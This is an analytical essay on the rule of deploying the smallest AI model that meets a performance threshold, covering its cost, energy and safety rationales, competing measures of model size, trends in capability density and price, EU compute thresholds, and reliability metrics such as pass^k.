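# Choosing the smallest AI model that is good enough

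## The principle and the argument behind it

The smallest-sufficient rule is to deploy the smallest AI model whose performance on a task reaches a set threshold. A company that wants software to sort its support emails would decide how accurate the sorting has to be, find out which available models are that accurate, and choose the smallest of them, even if a larger one would sort a few more emails correctly. Government departments, software companies and AI researchers recommend versions of this rule. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (Siraj and Barbati, 2026) names it as one of two common ways to choose a model. The other is to take the model that leads a public ranking.

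A model here is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Most of the models discussed are language models, which take in text and produce text. The numbers inside the function are its parameters, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs fit a large body of examples. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters; in 2025, a language model with 7 billion was small and one with 175 billion was large. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers usually charge by the token. Inference is running a trained model on a new input. In a guide for web developers, Google (2025) treats training as a fixed cost and inference as a cost that grows with use, which developers can therefore control by choosing a different model. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on examples of one particular job.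 A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, with a scoring method, used to compare models.

In symbols, let M be the set of models on offer, s(m) the size of a model m, p(m) its performance on the task, and τ the threshold. The rule is then:

minimise s(m) over all m in M for which p(m) ≥ τ

The rule treats performance only as a pass or a fail. Suppose three models have 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and sort 88, 93 and 97 per cent of the emails correctly. With τ at 90 per cent, the rule selects the 8-billion model, and the largest model's four extra points make no difference. With τ at 94, it selects the largest model, which is almost nine times as big. With τ at 98, no model qualifies, so the company has to lower its standard, redesign the task or leave the sorting to people. An alternative is to weigh accuracy against size directly, for example by subtracting a penalty from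 each score for every billion parameters, but then someone has to decide how many extra parameters a point of accuracy justifies. The rule avoids that decision but requires someone to choose τ.

### Money, energy and safety

People who recommend small models give three different reasons. It matters which one they give, because a fact that refutes one may not refute the others.

The most common reason to choose a smaller model is its lower price. It uses less computation per token, so the provider can charge less for it. Google adds that a developer who picks a smaller model stops paying for abilities the application never uses.

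Public bodies and environmental groups recommend smaller models because they use less energy. Defra, the British environment department, tells teams that build with AI to "Use the smallest model that meets your needs" in its *Sustainability* guidance, explaining that larger models use more energy per request. The Green Software Foundation's *Use right-sized and energy-efficient AI models* ties the advice to a formula for the carbon intensity of software, (E × I) + M per R, where E is the energy used, I is the carbon emitted per unit of that energy, M is the carbon emitted in making the hardware, and R is the unit of service over which the total is spread. A smaller model lowers E and, over time, M. The foundation specifies that right-sizing lowers the score directly when R is one inference or one token. This leaves open whether it also lowers the score when R is a completed task, the unit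 Siraj and Barbati use throughout their analysis.

The safety reason, which is less often spelled out, is that a smaller model is easier for people to understand and check, and can do less damage. Scientific American's *When It Comes to AI Models, Bigger Isn’t Always Better* quotes Brenden Lake, a computational cognitive scientist at New York University: "I'd rather try to understand a million parameters than a billion parameters." The same article acknowledges that cause and effect often remain hard to trace in smaller models too. Lake's example is also far from deployment practice, since a 7-billion-parameter model, small by current usage, is 7,000 times the size of the one he would rather study. And some advocates of small models treat safety as a reason to use a larger model. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, makes small models the default but reserves large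 ones for a few hard cases, including safety-critical judgment.

Confidentiality is a somewhat separate consideration from these three. In a letter that NVIDIA (2025) published on its research site, a reader, Alexei Novikov, pointed out that many banks cannot send customer data to an outside provider's model. A bank can avoid this problem by using a model small enough to run on its own machines. The benefit comes from where the model runs, so a large model would work as well if the bank could afford the servers for it.

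### The case for small models in agents

The fullest argument for the rule concerns agents, which are software that uses a language model to carry out a task in a series of steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a payment system. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a position paper from NVIDIA's research arm, Belcak, Heinrich, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue that small models are powerful enough for most of the calls an agent makes to a language model, better suited to them and cheaper. They call a model small if it fits on a common consumer device and answers one user's agent quickly enough to be practical. In 2025, most models below 10 billion parameters met this definition. They don't set a fixed size because a model that counts as large today may count as small later.

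Belcak and colleagues observe that an agent uses very little of what a general-purpose model can do. Long prompts and surrounding code confine the model to a few narrow, repeated jobs, such as filling in the arguments of a tool call or summarising a document in a set format. A small model fine-tuned on just those jobs should therefore suffice. It may even be better at keeping to the single format that the receiving code requires, because it was trained on only that format. The researchers estimate that serving a model of 70 to 175 billion parameters involves 10 to 30 times the latency, energy use and computation of serving one of 7 billion, and that fine-tuning the smaller model takes a few hours on graphics processors.

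The claim that small models are powerful enough is based on benchmark results. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models on commonsense reasoning and code generation while running about 15 times faster. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools. Hugging Face's SmolLM2 models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, matched 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier. These figures come from the small models' own developers, and some of them compare a new small model with an old large one. Such comparisons are fair evidence for the rule as long as the standard for "good enough" hasn't changed. If users now expect what this year's large models deliver, matching an older one does little to show that a small model is good enough.

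Belcak and colleagues address the objection that a larger model of the same generation will always understand language better, however narrow the task. Scaling laws, which describe how measured performance improves with model size, seem to support this. They reply that these laws assume a fixed model design, whereas developers now design small models differently, that fine-tuning can close the gap on a given task, and that a small model can use extra computation at inference to become more reliable. The third reply is questionable, because the extra computation offsets some of what the small model saves. The objection largely doesn't apply to the smallest-sufficient rule anyway, since the small model only has to reach τ, not match the larger one.

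Belcak and colleagues concede a second objection in part. A provider that serves one large model to thousands of customers keeps its machines busy, while a company running its own specialised small model may leave its machines idle half the day and must pay engineers to maintain them. Belcak and colleagues consider the question unsettled and think the answer depends on the case.

How much could small models take over? To get an idea, the group examined three open-source agents.

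| Agent | What it does | Work suited to a small model | Work left to a large model | Estimated share of calls a small model could take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Imitates a software company, with roles such as product manager and engineer | Routine code, output that follows a template | Architecture, adaptive planning, debugging | About 60% |
| Open Operator | Automates workflows | Simple commands, routing, templated messages | Multi-step reasoning, long conversations | About 40% |
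| Cradle | Operates ordinary programs from screenshots | Repeated interactions, click sequences learned in advance | Changing interfaces, unstructured errors | About 70% |

The percentages are judgments. For each agent, Belcak and colleagues listed the kinds of call, sorted them into routine and demanding, and estimated a figure. They report no count of logged calls and no test of how swapping in a small model affected the finished work. The figures also assume "appropriately specialized" small models. To produce these, the paper recommends logging the agent's calls, removing sensitive data, grouping the calls into recurring tasks, choosing a small model for each task, fine-tuning it on the logged examples (10,000 to 100,000 as a rule of thumb), and repeating the process as usage changes. The price per token doesn't include this labour. Nor is the share of calls a small model can handle the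 same as the share of the work it can do. For example, debugging may be a minority of MetaGPT's calls and still determine whether the program runs.

Google's advice is more modest and easier to follow. web.dev's *Choose a small, efficient model* (2025), a page on the company's site for web developers, sums it up as "Prototype big, deploy small". The developer first tries the task on the largest model available to learn whether it is possible, then collects inputs with ideal outputs as the standard of success. The developer then tests models from the smallest upwards, improving the prompts as needed, until one gives acceptable responses.

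This procedure applies the smallest-sufficient rule, and it distinguishes tasks that no model can do from those that only larger models can do. Its weakness is that it stops at the first model that passes. If ten small models all fall just short of the standard, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of passing a short test by luck, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A developer who works upwards will then deploy a model that isn't good enough. Using a long test set, or retesting the model that passes on a fresh one, reduces this risk.

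### Firms and cheaper models in 2026

By the middle of 2026, company leaders were citing cost as a reason to use smaller models. Aditya Soni reported in the South African newspaper *Business Day* that the heads of Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Coinbase had all said smaller, cheaper models could handle a big share of corporate needs. Many companies had recently encouraged heavy AI use and taken rising consumption as a sign of productivity, until they saw the bills. Uber reportedly spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months after its staff rushed to adopt coding tools, and management capped usage.

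Although prices per token were falling, the cost of completing a task rose, according to Soni, as AI companies moved from flat subscriptions to charging by use and as tasks came to involve more steps and longer inputs. Companies using AI responded by sending simple work to cheap models and keeping expensive ones for complex work such as coding. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to many providers' models, the share of tokens going to open-source models rose from 34 per cent in January to 65 per cent in June, according to a note from the bank Citi. Citi also put the price of Chinese models as low as 18 cents per million tokens, compared with an average of $4 for the top models.

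These numbers show firms moving to cheaper models, but not necessarily to smaller ones, because neither an open-source licence nor a price of 18 cents indicates how many parameters a model has. OpenRouter's customers are also not representative of businesses in general. Soni notes that open-source developers such as DeepSeek do well among startups but struggle to win over large companies, which worry about security.

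The difference between cheap and small grew more visible in September, when the leading laboratories cut their prices. Mills (2026) reports in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* that OpenAI told Axios its new GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna would halve the cost for its top business customers compared with the previous versions, and that Anthropic put the running cost of Claude Opus 5.5 about 40 per cent below that of Opus 5. A buyer who cares only about money might reasonably stay with a top model after such cuts. Mills also cites an analysis by the trading firm Citadel Securities, which found that total spending on AI rose as the price per token fell because customers used more, a pattern economists call the Jevons paradox. This pattern weakens the energy reason for choosing a small model more than the money reason, because a company may be content with a larger bill if it gets more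 work done, but the extra work still uses electricity.

### Older principles of using no more than one needs

The rule resembles established principles in economics, computer security, web design and the ethics of technology. Each limits something to what a purpose requires, but they limit different things, and the reasons for the older principles often do not apply to choosing an AI model.

Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), asked how people choose when they cannot compute the best option. He proposed that they sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, look through the alternatives one at a time, and take the first satisfactory one. For example, a person selling a house sets an acceptance price and takes an offer that exceeds it. In two chess positions that Simon tried, sixteen further moves allowed about 10²⁴ legal variations, but a player looking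 for a clearly good move could get by with examining fewer than 100. This approach is now commonly called satisficing, which Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon’s bounded rationality*, list among the paper's themes.

Google's procedure is satisficing with a fixed order of search. Simon had no theory of the order in which people examine alternatives, but a developer who tests models from smallest to largest ensures that the first satisfactory one is also the smallest. Satisficing saves effort for the chooser, whereas the smallest-sufficient rule saves resources when the model runs and can make choosing more laborious, since the developer has to test a series of models. Simon's standard was also stricter in one respect. In his basic procedure, an alternative is satisfactory only if all of its possible outcomes are, so a model that sorts 93 per cent of emails correctly fails because it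 sorts the other 7 per cent incorrectly. Simon also expected the standard, which he called the aspiration level, to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find. If that holds for AI, cheap and capable models will raise τ, and a model that is sufficient today will eventually fall below it.

Two more related principles come from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial whose design principles computer scientists still teach. One is economy of mechanism, which means minimising the complexity of a design. *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a set of lecture slides, phrases it as "Keep the design as simple and small as possible", and *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* explains that a simpler design is easier to test and validate. The principle depends on having parts that one person wrote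 for a purpose and another can review, and a model's parameters are not like that. Reducing them from 70 billion to 7 billion still leaves too many for a reviewer to read.

Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the access its job requires, so that an error or an intruder can do little with it. This looks like the closest precedent for the safety reason for choosing a smaller model, but it is also where the analogy fails most clearly. Saltzer and Schroeder define a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading a file rather than writing to it. An administrator can list, grant and revoke every permission. Nobody can list everything a language model can do, and choosing a smaller one removes abilities without showing which ones. Access and ability also vary independently, so a small model with full access to a payment system can misdirect a payment,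 while a very capable model with no access to it cannot.

*The Rule of Least Power* (Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn, 2006), a finding of the World Wide Web Consortium's architecture group, recommends using the least powerful computer language suitable for a purpose on the web. It minimises the language's expressive power so that other people and programs can analyse what somebody publishes. If a weather service publishes its data in a plain descriptive format, anyone can tabulate, average or plot them, but if the data are inside a program, the only general way to learn what the program does is to run it. Less powerful languages are also easier to secure. For example, a correct processor for simple text patterns is by definition free of many of the security holes that a general programming language opens.

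The "by definition" part of the argument does not apply to AI. When a language is restricted, one knows before running anything that whole classes of behaviour are ruled out. Shrinking a neural network gives no such guarantee, so one still has to run the small model to see what it does. Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn also advise simplifying far enough but not too far, because clumsy attempts to work around a language that is too limited create complexity of their own. This caution applies rather well to AI, since surrounding a weak model with retries, checks and special cases can create the same problem.

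Proportionality, paired with "do no harm", is the first principle in UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The organisation's 193 member states adopted the text on 23 November 2021, and AlgorithmWatch's *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* praised it for favouring resource-conserving development. In its usual legal sense, proportionality limits a measure to what a legitimate aim requires, to minimise the burden on the people affected. That burden depends on more than a model's size, so even a small face-recognition model can be a disproportionate way to check who enters a school. The proportionate choice may also be to use no AI at all. The smallest-sufficient rule cannot lead to that choice because it only selects among models. Defra fills this gap by also advising people to use a search or a simple script where that does the job.

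### Six premises

Since the older principles do not lend the rule their reasons, it needs its own. Put together from what its advocates say, the argument has six premises:

1. Size is measurable and tracks what one wants to save. If a model with fewer parameters can cost more or draw more power than a bigger one, the smallest model is not the thrifty choice.
2. A threshold can capture what the task needs. The deployer must be able to say in advance how good is good enough, and extra quality above that line must be worth little.
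3. The smallest model above the threshold is not wasteful overall. Retries, longer outputs and human repairs must not use up what the smaller model saves on each call.
4. A smaller model needs less oversight, so that people and monitoring software spend less on checking it, or catch more for the same effort.
5. A smaller model can do less harm, whether through its own errors or in the hands of someone who misuses it.
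6. Tests show what a model can do.

The money and energy reasons don't depend on the claims about oversight and harm, except that checking costs money too. Small models would still be worth choosing for their lower cost if they were no safer than large ones, and for their safety if they wasted electricity. All three reasons depend on the threshold, because "sufficient" has no meaning without it. They also depend on the tests, because a deployer can't observe p(m) directly and sees only a score on a sample of work.

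Errors in the tests affect some of these reasons more than others. If a test understates what a model can do, the email company rejects a model that would have been good enough and pays for a bigger one, which wastes money but does no serious harm. But if the company relied on the same test to show that its model lacks some dangerous ability, it now runs a model that has the ability, without a safeguard against it. An overstated score does harm by letting through a model that falls short of τ on the real emails.

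## What makes a model small

The first premise of the argument for the smallest-sufficient rule is that size is measurable and tracks what one wants to save. This assumes that a model's size, s(m), is a single number. Developers, cloud providers and regulators use several measures of size, and a model can be smaller than another by one measure but larger by a different one.

### The measures of size

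The total number of parameters largely determines how much memory a model needs, because a computer normally has to hold all of them in memory to run the model. Memory also depends on numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each parameter. N parameters at b bits each take up N × b / 8 bytes, so 8 billion parameters need 16 gigabytes at 16 bits and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The model also needs some working memory for the text it is processing.

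A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into blocks called experts, and a small component picks a few of them for each token. The parameters used for a token are called active parameters. Their number determines how much computation the token takes, which is roughly two arithmetic operations (a multiplication and an addition) per active parameter.

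*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes two models that illustrate the conflict. Both are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B A3B is a mixture of experts with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, while Google's Gemma 4 31B is dense. The formulas above give the memory and operations in this table.

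| Measure | Qwen3.6 35B A3B | Gemma 4 31B | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 35 billion | 31 billion | Gemma |
| Memory for parameters at 4 bits | 17.5 GB | 15.5 GB | Gemma |
| Active parameters | 3 billion | 31 billion | Qwen |
| Operations per token | about 6 billion | about 62 billion | Qwen |

Gemma is the smaller model when measured by memory, but Qwen is smaller by a factor of ten when measured by computation. The deployer can apply the rule only after deciding whether to save memory or computation.

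Whether the total or active parameter count tracks ability more closely also depends on the ability. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested how many obscure facts models could recall, such as the founding year of a little-known university. Among mixture-of-experts models, the total count accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in scores and the active count for only 41 per cent. A model like Qwen may therefore recall facts more like a large model, even though it needs only about as much computation as a small one.

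Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model, commonly approximated as six per active parameter per training token. Meta's largest Llama-1 model had 65 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations. The 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 has about an eighth as many parameters but took more operations to train, about 7.2 × 10²³, because it trained on 15 trillion tokens. A deployer saves nothing on training by choosing one over the other, because both are already trained.

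Inference compute per task is closer to what a deployer pays for. It is roughly 2 × (active parameters) × (tokens processed), so a small model that reasons at length can use more than a large one that answers briefly. Counting operations leaves out the time a chip spends moving data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a page of summaries from a research institute that tracks AI, estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, based on an index that combines computing capacity with memory and communication between chips. Raw computing capacity grew only 2.6 times.

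Energy use rises with model size, but much less than proportionally. *Small is Sufficient* (da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues, 2025) lists parameters and energy use for pairs of models that do the same job. In text classification, a model with 8 billion parameters uses 2.2 times the energy of one with 435 million, though it is about 18 times the size. In translation, a model 15 times the size of another uses four times the energy. Two image generators that both have about 3 billion parameters differ by 22 per cent in energy use. Choosing the smaller model saved energy in these pairs, but estimating the saving from parameter counts would greatly overstate it.

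Price is the easiest measure to look up but the least informative about the model itself, because it also reflects the provider's profit margin, discounts and competition. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found three kinds of price for one model at its release: the developer's discounted launch price, the developer's ordinary price as recorded by a marketplace, and resellers' prices.

For closed models, which run only on their developers' servers, price is often a buyer's only indication of size, since the leading laboratories do not publish parameter counts. Li tried to estimate the counts from how much the models know. A network can store a limited number of facts per parameter, so a model that recalls more obscure facts probably has more parameters. Li asked models of known size 1,400 factual questions, fitted a line relating their scores to the logarithm of their parameter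 counts, and used the line to estimate the sizes of closed models. By Li's own account, the 90 per cent interval runs from about a third of each estimate to about three times it.

Benjamin and Lawrence reran an earlier version of this work for *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. They found that Li's code rounded negative scores up to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that about 9 per cent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. They took the gap as a sign that the method was fragile and did not present the lower figure as the true size. A deployer therefore cannot apply the rule to closed models with parameters as s(m). The deployer can still compare prices, or measure tokens and response times, but these are different quantities from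 parameter count.

### Making a model smaller

Developers have three common ways of deriving a small model from a large one, and each reduces a different measure of size.

Quantisation stores the parameters at lower precision, which changes their values slightly. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory they take up by three quarters, and the model usually runs faster because the chip has less data to move. Quantisation doesn't change the number of parameters, the design of the network or the number of multiplications per token.

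Pruning removes parameters that seem to contribute little. A developer can delete whole neurons or layers, which reduces both memory and computation. The developer can also set scattered individual parameters to zero, but this saves little unless the software and hardware can skip the zeros. The remaining parameters keep their trained values until the developer trains the model further to recover lost performance.

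Distillation trains a new, smaller model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student has its own parameters and can have any design, so it doesn't have to reuse any part of the teacher's network, and the teacher stays unchanged. The student's training compute can look very low because it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

A compressed model can pass the same benchmark as its original and still behave differently elsewhere, so the deployer has to test the compressed version. Compressing a large model also isn't always the best way to get a small one. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* lists GLM-4.6, a large model compressed to roughly 2 bits per parameter, at about 110 gigabytes with a score of 33. Gemma 4 26B A4B at 4 bits scores 31 and takes 14 gigabytes, about an eighth of the memory.

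### The densing law

The comparison between GLM and Gemma is an example of something more general: the number of parameters needed for a given benchmark score has been falling quickly. Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how quickly. They define a model's capability density as

ρ = N_effective / N_actual

where N_actual is the model's parameter count and N_effective is the number of parameters that a reference model would need to reach the same score. A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

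To find N_effective, the researchers related the reference models' sizes to their scores in two steps. They first fitted an equation that predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from its parameter count and the amount of training data. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts benchmark score from loss. They used the curve and the equation in reverse to convert any other model's score into an effective size.

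Xiao and colleagues applied this to 29 open models released since Llama-1 in February 2023. Llama-1 had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density achieved so far:

ln(ρ_max) = A·t + B

With t in days, A came to about 0.0073, so density doubled every ln 2 / 0.0073 ≈ 95 days. The journal version, published in November 2025, expanded the data to 51 models and extended it to April 2025. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* gives the journal version's doubling time as 3.5 months. At that rate, density grows almost 11-fold in a year, so a score that took 70 billion parameters would take about 6.5 billion a year later.

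This result needs some caution. The line follows the densest model at each date, so it shows the best that developers have achieved, not the typical release. Most of the scores come from the developers' own reports, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have been trained on material resembling the tests, which would inflate their density. The team also develops the MiniCPM models, which were used for part of the reference curve and include one of the two densest models in the 2024 paper. The law covers base models before any fine-tuning, while most companies use fine-tuned versions.

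Of the pruned and distilled models that Xiao and colleagues checked in the same paper, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original. The others, including the 1-billion and 3-billion versions of Llama-3.2, lost a larger share of their effective size than of their actual size. The researchers suspect that developers trained these models too little after shrinking them. The rise in density came mainly from training on more and better data, not from cutting down existing models.

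Li's test of factual recall sets a limit to the law. A model can learn a more economical way to reason or follow instructions, but no trick lets it derive the founding year of an obscure university, so it has to store the year somewhere. If density applied to such facts, scores at a fixed size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open-weight models they rose by 0.13 points, and the confidence interval included zero. Benjamin and Lawrence, who found so much wrong with the size estimates, tried to break this result by adjusting for developer and model family and by changing the scoring, and it held each time. They point out that it doesn't refute the densing law in general, which Xiao and colleagues never tested on rare facts. (They also call the densing law paper "very suspect" and offered to explain why in a later post.)

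The two findings are broadly compatible because they concern different kinds of job. Last year's parameter count is a poor guide to what a model needs now to follow instructions or transform a text, but the count needed for jobs that depend on knowing many rare facts without looking them up has barely changed. A company can often turn the second kind of job into the first by giving the model a database to search.

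### The price of a fixed capability

A model that reaches the same score with fewer parameters should cost less to use. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) checked this in *The Price of Progress* by calculating what it cost to run whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer, then estimated how the cost of reaching a constant score changed over time. Counting tokens matters because newer models often reason at length, so a model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use.

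The cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the models that gave the best score for the money. The benchmarks covered science questions, competition mathematics and software engineering, though there was little data on software. To separate the effect of better models from that of cheaper chips and thinner profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any provider can sell, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall in cost was about a factor of 3 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the figure as 3.22, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

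On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, but the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. The average hides this difference, which matters for the smallest-sufficient rule because people mostly use small models for undemanding work, where there was less left to save. The cost of running the best models available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because they were bigger and reasoned for longer. A company that always takes the top model therefore faces rising costs, even though the price of meeting any fixed standard is falling.

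Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* found that the price per token for a fixed score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives an estimate of very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, with an example from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 per cent of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to solve the same share. The cost fell only to a third, which implies that each token had become almost three times as expensive, so the newer model would have looked like the worse buy to anyone comparing prices per token.

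Zhu reports a much slower decline. Using about 21,000 posted prices and a capability scale built from benchmark scores, Zhu estimates that the price per token for models of equal capability fell about 40 per cent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. By comparison, a five- to ten-fold fall is a drop of 80 to 90 per cent. Part of the gap arises because Gundlach and colleagues follow the best deals at each moment, whereas Zhu estimates a price for the whole range of models on sale and weights each model equally, whether or not anyone buys it. In a subset of 56 models with usage data from 2025, weighting by use made the decline considerably steeper.

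Zhu reported a result on the price of a completed task, the quantity that Gundlach and colleagues come closest to measuring, but withdrew it in the current version of the paper. Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. One of the resulting series rises by 0.79 a year in logarithms, another falls by 0.48, and every interval includes zero, so these data neither confirm nor contradict the steep decline that Gundlach and colleagues found. Gundlach and colleagues have better evidence on this question because their token counts come from the benchmark runs themselves, but their data end in November 2025.

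Zhu's most useful finding for a deployer is that the posted price of an existing model fell by only 7 per cent a year. Nearly all of the improvement came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price, so a company has to switch models to get it. The improvement also came in bursts. New releases in February and September 2025 account for half of the total decline, and there was no measurable decline from January to July 2026.

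Suppose the company with the support emails correctly chose its 8-billion-parameter model a year ago as the smallest that reached its threshold. If the emails haven't changed, the model still sorts them as well as it did. But it is probably no longer the smallest sufficient model, because the models on offer have changed. If the job is easy and the bill is small, the saving from switching may not cover the work of testing a replacement. If the job needed one of the best models a year ago, a much cheaper one may now do it. Because prices fall in steps, it makes more sense to look again when a notable small model comes out than on a fixed date each year.

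### Training compute as a legal measure

Lawmakers also need a way to single out the most capable models without testing every one. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act uses training compute because, according to its preamble, compute is one of the relevant approximations of what a model can do. The provider of a model above the threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

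Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so Llama-3.1-405B, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, used roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold. An 8-billion-parameter model would need more than 200 trillion training tokens to cross it, so most models that people call small are far below it. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission set a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations as a sign that a model that generates text, images or video counts as general-purpose. The 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 exceeds this lower threshold, which brings lighter duties such as documentation.

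Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, objected to such thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, distillation and more compute at inference can all make a model more capable without moving it over the threshold, and smaller models regularly outperform larger, older ones. Efficiency estimates support her argument. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed score in image classification halves every nine months. If language models improve at a similar rate, a model just below 10²⁵ today can do considerably more than one just below it in 2024.

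Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend the measure for a narrower purpose in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A developer can calculate training compute before training begins, outsiders can check it to some extent, and it correlates with capability well enough to identify models that deserve a closer look. They would use it only as a first filter and base decisions about safeguards on evaluations of the model itself. The Act partly works this way. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite being above the line, and the Commission can designate a model below the line or change the figure. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

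The densing law also affects training compute less than parameter count, because developers raised density largely by training small models on far more data, which adds to the compute even as the parameter count falls. A legal threshold based on parameter count would therefore have gone out of date faster. But a deployer can infer from a model being below 10²⁵ only that the law doesn't presume a systemic risk. The model may still be expensive to run, and a distilled model can fall below the threshold with much of the ability of a teacher that is above it.

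## What makes a model sufficient

The argument for the smallest-sufficient rule also assumes that a threshold, τ, can express what the task requires. τ is usually a level of average accuracy, the share of test items a model gets right. But two models with the same average can differ in which items they get wrong, whether they get them wrong every time, and how much damage the wrong answers do.

### Four standards for one task

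Suppose the company with the support emails tests a model on 1,000 of them, 900 in English and 100 in Polish, and runs the model five times on each. It counts filing a report of a stolen card as spam as a severe error. The results might look like this:

| Standard | Result | Requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 92% | At least 90% | Pass |
| Right on all five runs | 84% | At least 90% | Fail |
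| Accuracy on the worst group (Polish emails) | 74% | At least 90% | Fail |
| Severe errors | 6 per 1,000 | At most 1 per 1,000 | Fail |

In an invented example, a model sorts 840 of 1,000 emails correctly every time and the other 160 correctly half the time, so it averages 920 correct, or 92 per cent. If 900 of the emails are in English and 100 are in Polish, the same model could sort 94 per cent of the English emails and 74 per cent of the Polish ones correctly.

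Pass^k is the chance that k attempts at a task all succeed, and pass@k is the chance that at least one does. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, estimates pass^k for a task by counting the successes, c, in n attempts and computing C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. A model that succeeds on six of eight attempts has an estimated pass^4 of C(6, 4) / C(8, 4) = 15/70, or about 21 per cent. The benchmark averages these estimates over all the tasks.

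The model that completes the most tasks at least once may not be the one that completes the most tasks on every attempt. In one *Bank-World* setting with 25 tasks and eight attempts at each, a Grok model completed 20 tasks at least once, a Gemini model 19 and an Opus model 17. But Opus completed six tasks on all eight attempts, Grok one and Gemini none. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports a similar result from 507 business tasks with 20 attempts at each. Qwen3.8-27B, which a company might pick for its size, succeeded at least once on 89 per cent of the tasks but every time on only 11 per cent. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on average success but second on success in all 20 attempts.

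A successful demonstration is weak evidence that a small model is sufficient. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models on jobs that involve calling web services. The models' scores spanned seven percentage points when one success in five attempts was enough, but 44 points when all five attempts had to succeed.

How much the company's own 84 per cent matters depends on how it uses the model. It sorts each email once, so over many emails its customers experience the 92 per cent. Repeated success matters more for an agent that does the same job every night, because one bad night may cause trouble. Errors are also easier to work around when they are consistent. A model that always fails on the same 20 per cent of tasks has a pass^5 of 80 per cent, and its users can learn to give those tasks to someone else. They can't do that if the model fails at random 20 per cent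 of the time, which gives it a pass^5 of 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent.

Real models seem to fall between these extremes. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model completed 81.6 per cent of simulated retail-service tasks on average, and 56.1 per cent of them in all four attempts. If its failures had been purely random, the second figure would have been 44 per cent, so some of its failures were concentrated on particular tasks. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) varies the request instead of repeating it. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 78.7 per cent of the time, but it completed all ten examples for only 40.6 per cent of task types. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, that share was 9.1 per cent.

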